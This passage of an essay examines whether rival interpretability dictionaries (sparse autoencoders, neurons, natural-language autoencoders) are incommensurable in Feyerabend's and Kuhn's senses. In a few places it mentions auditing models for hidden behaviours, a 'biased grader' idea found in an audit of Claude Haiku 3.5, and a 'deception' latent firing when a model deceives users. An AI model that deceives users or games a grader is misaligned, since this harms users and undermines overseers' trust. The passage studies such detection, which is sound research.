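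A more basic objection is that a description can identify an activation without being true of it. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, replying to Anthropic's summary of the method, which calls an explanation good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". They imagine a description in two halves. The first lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first half. If so, replacing the second half with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class would hardly change the score.

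Some evidence supports them. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims, losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one. Among false claims, losing one on a related subject hurt more than losing an unrelated one, so the reconstructor evidently uses claims that are false but related. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. But simple classifiers that read the activations directly were better at sorting them into categories.

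Interventions provide a separate check. Claude Opus 4.6 tends to finish a certain couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the model's activation at the line break before the rhyme mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half of the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests can show what a state does, but point out that this evidence doesn't come from the reconstruction score.

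### A flexible enough map can link anything

Any converter with adjustable parts faces a similar problem. It may succeed because two descriptions correspond, or because the converter itself does the work.

Researchers have studied this in causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Suppose the algorithm adds three numbers by first storing the sum of the first two. To test whether a network does this, a researcher runs it on 1 + 1 + 4 but replaces the part that should hold the stored sum with its value from a run on 2 + 3 + 7. If the network works like the algorithm, it should answer 5 + 4 = 9. In the strictest version, which *Parasite Features* (2026) calls constructive abstraction, the stored sum has to be in particular neurons, and the network's answers must match the algorithm's for every pair of inputs. Looser versions first pass the activations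 through an alignment map, in case the network stores the sum in another form.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, with no limit on the map, there is always one that aligns a network with an algorithm. The paper compares leaving the activations unchanged, rotating or reflecting them with a linear map, and transforming them with a reversible neural network of adjustable size. More complex maps produced alignments even when the networks could not do the task.

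A feature dictionary could have no content and just give every activation a different serial number. A large enough converter could still learn which of B's latents go with each number and translate perfectly on the texts it had seen. Its success would show only that the serial numbers identify the activations. Šekrst and Geld make the same point about NLA descriptions.

A translation between dictionaries therefore needs a limit on the map's complexity as well as a score. A reasonable limit is to rebuild each latent as a weighted sum of only a few latents in the other dictionary, and to test the weights on new text. The latent for plural nouns meets this limit easily, because it equals the sum of the latents for regular and irregular plurals. The same procedure should be run on a control, such as a dictionary with its firing records shuffled, to measure how well the map scores when there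 is nothing to translate. Conversion by reconstruction has no trained parts of its own, but it is hard for a reader to follow, because the matrix W_B D_A between EleutherAI's dictionary for layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama Scope one has about 34 billion weights.

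## Are rival dictionaries incommensurable in Feyerabend's sense?

Two dictionaries can be hard to translate into each other without being incommensurable. Feyerabend applied the term to theories, and a dictionary by itself is a list of labeled vectors. It becomes part of a theory when someone claims that its entries are the parts the model computes with. To meet Feyerabend's conditions, that theory must be universal, people must read it as a description of the model, and its principles must rule out the basic concepts of the rival theory.

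Writers on interpretability have drawn on other philosophers of science. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that explanations of neural networks are theory-laden, citing Kuhn, Pierre Duhem and Karl Popper in support. Lee Sharkey, who helped develop parameter decomposition, used Kuhn's account of paradigms in 2025 to divide the field's history into periods. Nobody appears to have tested feature dictionaries against Feyerabend's conditions, so applying them here extends his argument to a case he did not discuss.

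### Two seeds of one SAE

Two SAEs that differ only in their seeds may share fewer than half of their latents, but they come from the same theory. Both are trained on the assumption that an activation is a sum of a few directions, and both minimise the same loss. The theory and the data allow several good solutions, which philosophers call underdetermination, and the seed affects which one training reaches.

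The dictionaries share one set of principles, so their principles can't conflict. The dictionaries aren't deductively disjoint either. In the toy example of the activation (3, 4), anyone can work out the two-latent description from the one-latent description. For real SAEs, converting one dictionary's description through the reconstructed activation gives approximately the other dictionary's description.

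A realist could reply that the two runs do contradict each other. Suppose someone claims that dictionary A lists all the model's features, but dictionary B has a latent for abbreviated country names in court citations that A lacks. If A is complete, B's latent stands for nothing, much as Feyerabend said that a defeated theory's terms have "zero denotation". But the claim that A is complete conflicts with the claim that B's latent stands for a feature only if "feature" means the same in both, and then the conflict is an ordinary one, like that between Galileo's and Newton's laws of falling bodies. Probably neither dictionary is complete, since each run produces interpretable latents that the other lacks.

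The theorem by Nelson and colleagues supports the view that rival dictionaries are not incommensurable in Feyerabend's sense. It specifies what would have to be true for the two runs to agree, using terms that apply to both. Nobody could prove such a theorem about two theories with no concepts in common.

### Two SAE designs

Different designs involve different assumptions, such as flat boundaries between concepts for ReLU and an equal number of latents per concept for TopK. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that choosing TopK or JumpReLU means assuming that features are rarely both weakly active and important, because these designs discard weak signals.

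Researchers can state all of these assumptions in terms of directions, strengths and reconstruction error, and they can test them. For example, they could train a ReLU SAE, set its weakest strengths to zero, and measure how much the model's predictions change. A large change would count against TopK's assumption that weak features matter little, and supporters of TopK could not dismiss the result by claiming to mean something else by "strength". Hindupur and colleagues described ReLU and TopK with one formula, in which only the permitted set of strengths differs.

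Feyerabend would not have accepted a shared formula as proof of shared concepts. He thought "mass" changed its meaning in relativity because it became a relation. "Firing" seems to change its meaning in the same way under TopK, since a latent has to outrank other latents to fire.

The similarity is too limited to make the dictionaries incommensurable in Feyerabend's sense. He argues that relativity can't define classical mass exactly, but a researcher who uses ReLU can define exactly when a TopK latent fires, by computing every latent's score from the activation and checking whether that latent's score is among the K highest. The two designs therefore make different assumptions but rest on the same conception of what an activation is.

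The manifold account departs further from this picture, because it treats Wednesday as a position on a curve. Yet Bhalla and colleagues' formula reduces to the familiar model of directions when every manifold is a straight ray. Nagel expected a successful new theory to allow this kind of deduction, while Feyerabend thought it impossible between incommensurable theories.

### Learned features against neurons and weights

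The dispute over superposition is a more serious candidate for incommensurability. Cammarata contrasts studying the network's own neurons and circuits with starting from a list of hypothesised features and training a second model to extract them.

The two approaches rest on opposed principles. On the superposition view, a network that runs out of neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated things. It could have combined them in many other ways almost as well, so what a neuron groups together is largely an accident. Cammarata holds that the grouping has a reason, that neurons are the parts to study, and that the car feature researchers once thought was hidden among dog neurons does not exist. If this holds in general, the central concept of the superposition view applies to nothing, as Feyerabend required for incommensurability.

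The choice of principle also affects what researchers think they have observed. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to serve unrelated functions. Often it was detecting that the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it judged context only by earlier words. The record of the neuron's firing stayed the same but its interpretation changed, much as chemists reinterpreted their measurements of weight before and after combustion when they gave up phlogiston.

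Parameter decomposition changes the meaning of "feature". Sharkey treats mechanisms, which are parts of the weights that perform particular roles, as the basic units of a network. A feature is then a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Sharkey suspects that representations, which SAE researchers usually treat as basic, may be only a convenient simplification.

There are good reasons to doubt that any of this is incommensurability. These theories concern only neural networks, and Feyerabend excluded even the change from Ptolemy to Copernicus because it concerned only the planets. Views about superposition don't affect how a computer multiplies numbers or stores activations, so both sides can trust the same instruments for the same reasons. Feyerabend's footnote about simple generalisations leaves some room for narrower theories to be incommensurable, but his argument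 is much weaker for them because a theory outside the dispute is available.

Neurons and latents are also similar kinds of object. Shone and Dunlap interpret a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning that it adds a fixed vector in an amount that depends on the context. A latent contributes to a reconstructed activation in the same way. A researcher can therefore compare a neuron's vector with a latent's decoder direction without first deciding which is a real part of the model.

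A commenter suggested that Sharkey's argument for parameter decomposition, which breaks down a model's weights, worked about as well with activations in place of parameters. Sharkey replied that the method kept most of the earlier ideas and was not yet a new paradigm, but expected it to make terms such as "feature" and "circuit" less confusing.

### Successive paradigms

Sharkey's history gives another reason for doubt. In its first period, from about 2012 to 2021, just showing that networks contained interpretable structure was an achievement. Polysemantic neurons then caused a crisis, and from 2022 researchers turned to superposition and SAEs. Sharkey thinks another crisis began in 2025, after SAEs gave disappointing results on practical tasks.

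Sharkey calls these periods "waves", or mini-paradigms, within a larger paradigm inherited from neuroscience and early neural network research. The method of finding the inputs that most excite a neuron, for example, goes back to work on animal vision in 1959. Sharkey admits that this classification is subjective. If it is right, supporters of different waves share many methods and standards, so their terms are unlikely to differ completely in meaning.

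Sharkey tentatively proposed weights as the units for the next wave, but Cammarata's 2026 essay returned to neurons, the units of the first. Physics similarly returned to a question it had dropped. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Newton's success led physicists to stop asking what causes attraction between bodies, until general relativity made the question respectable again.

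Davidson's criticism also applies to the dispute over neurons. If Cammarata counts one job where a supporter of superposition counts three, they may mean different things by "job", or one of them may be wrong about the neuron. On Davidson's view, no evidence forces us to choose one explanation over the other. In the essay, Cammarata attaches little importance to the count and is more concerned with why things share a neuron. Both sides can investigate that by checking what later parts of the network use.

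Feyerabend could reply that he ruled out only the use of two incommensurable vocabularies in the same argument. But Cammarata uses both vocabularies in one argument, comparing what each view predicts about smaller networks and then training networks to find out which is right. The two views are therefore better described as rival theories that disagree about some local terms, such as "unrelated" and "job". This is closer to Kuhn's later version of incommensurability, which he extended to neighbouring specialities that exist at the same time.

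### Absorption and Kuhn's no-overlap principle

Feature absorption looks like an example of what Kuhn described, but the comparison fails. The plural latent fires on "mice" in only one of the two dictionaries, just as Ptolemy counted the sun as a planet and Copernicus didn't. Neither Kuhn nor the researchers who study absorption drew this comparison.

Kuhn's no-overlap principle rules out kinds that overlap only partly, as Ptolemy's planets and Copernicus's do. Absorption instead puts one latent's group entirely inside another's, as when dictionary B's plural latent covers everything that dictionary A's does except irregular plurals.

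The no-overlap principle doesn't hold even within a single dictionary. Fifty latents may fire on one token, and many pairs overlap without either latent including the other. Latents are more like "red" and "square" than like "dog" and "cat", since a thing can be both red and square. Kuhn's argument against adding a foreign kind to a vocabulary therefore doesn't apply to adding a foreign latent to a dictionary.

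In Kuhn's defence, the overlap was harmful because each kind comes with its own expectations. A latent labelled "plural nouns" would be expected to activate on "mice", and when it doesn't, the weighted sum of B's two latents corrects the error. Kuhn complained that Kitcher's reading of Priestley broke up a single concept, but this sum is one rule for both "cars" and "mice". Where no such sum exists, the translation fails because information is missing, not because the concepts clash.

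### Do researchers believe their dictionaries?

The argument so far has assumed that dictionaries meet Feyerabend's condition that people read the theories as descriptions, but this is doubtful. In 2024 Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, criticised what Smith called the strong feature hypothesis, which assumes that everything a network represents takes the form of a direction and that each direction has one meaning a person can understand in isolation. If both assumptions were true, a large enough dictionary would describe the model completely.

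Smith accepts a weaker claim, that networks represent many things as directions, but gives several arguments against the strong one:

- There may be no natural list of simple concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a compound of breeds, and it isn't clear whether "greyhound" should have its own entry.
- More entries don't always mean more understanding. In the limit, an SAE could have one latent for every training example. Smith compares this to a character in a story by Jorge Luis Borges who gives each number its own name and so loses the number system.
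- Some parts of a computation may correspond to nothing in the text. A program that repeats a step needs a counter, but a reader could not discover its meaning from the passages on which it is active.
- A system can act on knowledge that it doesn't store as a separate item. A chess program may prefer one move because of a search 200 moves deep, and no single place in the program then contains the reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation.

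The last two arguments also affect translation. If part of a model's knowledge is tacit, two dictionaries could match perfectly and both leave that part out. SAE researchers could reply that few of them hold the strong hypothesis. Smith partly agrees, but points out that the plan to make a model safe by listing and checking all its features depends on that hypothesis.

Smith also adapts a remark of Wittgenstein's to say that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that helped track whether a noun was singular or plural, although their behaviour across the whole dataset suggested a narrower role. Feyerabend's theory of meaning also came from Wittgenstein, but he held that a term gets its meaning from its use in a theory, so rival theorists mean different things by the same term. Smith's view supports the opposite conclusion for feature dictionaries,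 because the relevant use is in the network, which is the same for two teams studying the same model.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a more realist position. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could discover them. They argue that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, and that a researcher's explanation is faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations. On this view, explanations can be theory-laden and still have a common target. But two SAEs that reconstruct every activation equally well would seem to be equally faithful by this definition, even if they share few latents, so the definition alone gives no reason to prefer one dictionary over the other.

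Other researchers care less about finding the true parts. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. On this approach, researchers would keep using an SAE only if it helped with a task.

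Anthropic's team has made a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully through their interpretable components. Over the past year, it has shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers learn less from reading it. Another is that staff increasingly have to investigate why models have misbehaved.

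Feyerabend conceded that people who treat theories as instruments face no incommensurability. The same is true of someone who uses a neuron dictionary to detect harmful text and an SAE to steer a model. But the change in priorities doesn't make everyone an instrumentalist. According to Lindsey, investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. If an investigator sees a latent labelled "deception" fire and reports that the model was trying to deceive its users, the report is a claim about the model, so it matters whether the latent stands for deception.

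### Can activations and outputs serve as a neutral language?

Interpretability researchers have better access to their evidence than most scientists. They can record every activation exactly, repeat any experiment and change any part of the network. Suppose one team removes a neuron's contribution and another removes a latent's. Each team subtracts a list of numbers at a known site in the network. Even if the teams don't share a view of features, both can run both changes and agree on the result of each, such as a fall in the probability of "mouse" from 0.6 to 0.2.

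This is a stronger neutral language than Feyerabend allowed. It also depends less on human judgement than his substitute, the trained responses of observers, because software records the numbers. In Bogen and Woodward's terms, the probabilities are data, and the teams can check how they were produced without settling whether superposition is real.

The teams may still disagree about which experiment to run. Removing a neuron can mean setting its strength to zero or to its average, which can have different effects. A supporter of superposition may object that removing a neuron damages many features at once, so the result is weak evidence about any one of them. A supporter of neurons may object that subtracting a latent's direction produces an activation the model would never have had. Each can accept the other's measurements but deny that they resolve the question.

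Teams may also disagree about what counts as success. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, criticised the usual way of reporting how much an SAE damages a model's predictions. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because a model needs far more training to lower its loss by half a unit when the loss is already low. Inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually left a model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

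In the discussion that followed, Leo Gao of OpenAI agreed with that measure but wanted to count explanations of when latents fire as well. Nanda thought researchers didn't know how to evaluate SAEs, but that SAEs could still be useful. The three could agree on the loss figures for two dictionaries and still rank them differently.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that such choices are value-laden. Someone who wants a rough way to steer a model can accept a less precise explanation than someone who wants a safety guarantee. The researcher Dmitry Vaintrob has said that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that one must also choose how to measure precision.

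These disagreements over standards fit Kuhn's methodological incommensurability but give little support to Feyerabend's thesis about meaning. Bushnaq and Gao could easily explain their preferred measures to each other, so a neutral vocabulary for results exists. But people can't use it to rank the dictionaries until they decide what they want from them.

The vocabulary is also limited, because a table of probabilities doesn't show whether a latent for "delays" and one for "postponed events" capture the same concept. Adding English labels brings back the problems of interpretation that using probabilities avoids.

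### What would a Brownian motion test look like?

Testing rival dictionaries the way Perrin tested the kinetic theory would require a quantity that both teams can measure and a prediction that only one team had reason to make.

Cammarata's account of how neurons grow suggests such a test. It could work like this:

1. Train the same language model several times from different seeds.
2. In one copy, find pairs of passages that strongly activate the same neuron, although a separate text-comparison model rates the passages as unrelated.
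3. Count how many of these pairs also share a neuron in another copy.
4. Compare the count with that for randomly chosen pairs that look equally unrelated.

Suppose 2 per cent of the random pairs share a neuron in the second copy. If networks assign unrelated things to the same neuron arbitrarily, the figure for the selected pairs should also be near 2 per cent. It could be much higher if neurons come to respond to additional things because of the training data. For example, the intermediate step "diy" could make "iy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron repeatedly, even though the two might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished model.

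A supporter of superposition would have a good explanation for a high figure. Overlapping features interfere least if they seldom occur together, so a network might overlap the same pairs each time. Both sides would therefore have to state in advance whether they expect the recurring pairs to be those that rarely occur together in text or those connected by a chain of intermediate steps. Otherwise either side could adjust its theory afterwards, a tactic that Feyerabend thought could protect any universal theory from direct refutation.

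As with Perrin's test, people who study only the latents of one finished model would have little reason to collect these data. But once they had the results, they could see, without adopting Cammarata's concepts, that the results counted against arbitrary folding. The test would show the value of a rival theory, whether or not the rival was incommensurable.

### Merging dictionaries or keeping rivals

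Feyerabend's advice to keep rivals applies to theories, so it gives no reason to keep separate dictionaries from eight seeds of one SAE. A team that merges them mainly risks losing rare latents. Gerasimov and colleagues kept the latents that reappeared most often, which makes the dictionary more stable but could discard an entry that a safety investigator needs. A team could avoid this loss by listing the rare latents separately, with their reappearance rates.

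There is a stronger case for keeping dictionaries from different methods separate. Feyerabend thought that part of a theory's content lies in the alternatives it excludes, so people understand a theory better when they can compare it with a rival. In the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, the natural language autoencoder found the idea of a biased grader, but the SAE did not. If the auditors had kept only the entries that both methods shared, they would have lost that idea.

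Keeping rival dictionaries takes work, because each one needs training, labels, tests and people who know its peculiarities. Cammarata wants "rapid normal science" on neurons and circuits, borrowing Kuhn's term for detailed work within an accepted framework, and such work goes faster when a field settles on one set of units. But it is too early for the whole field to settle, because researchers still disagree about superposition and how to measure success. Teams can instead merge repeated runs of each method and test the resulting dictionaries on the same tasks. For example, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and another team could give an auditor an SAE for the same models.
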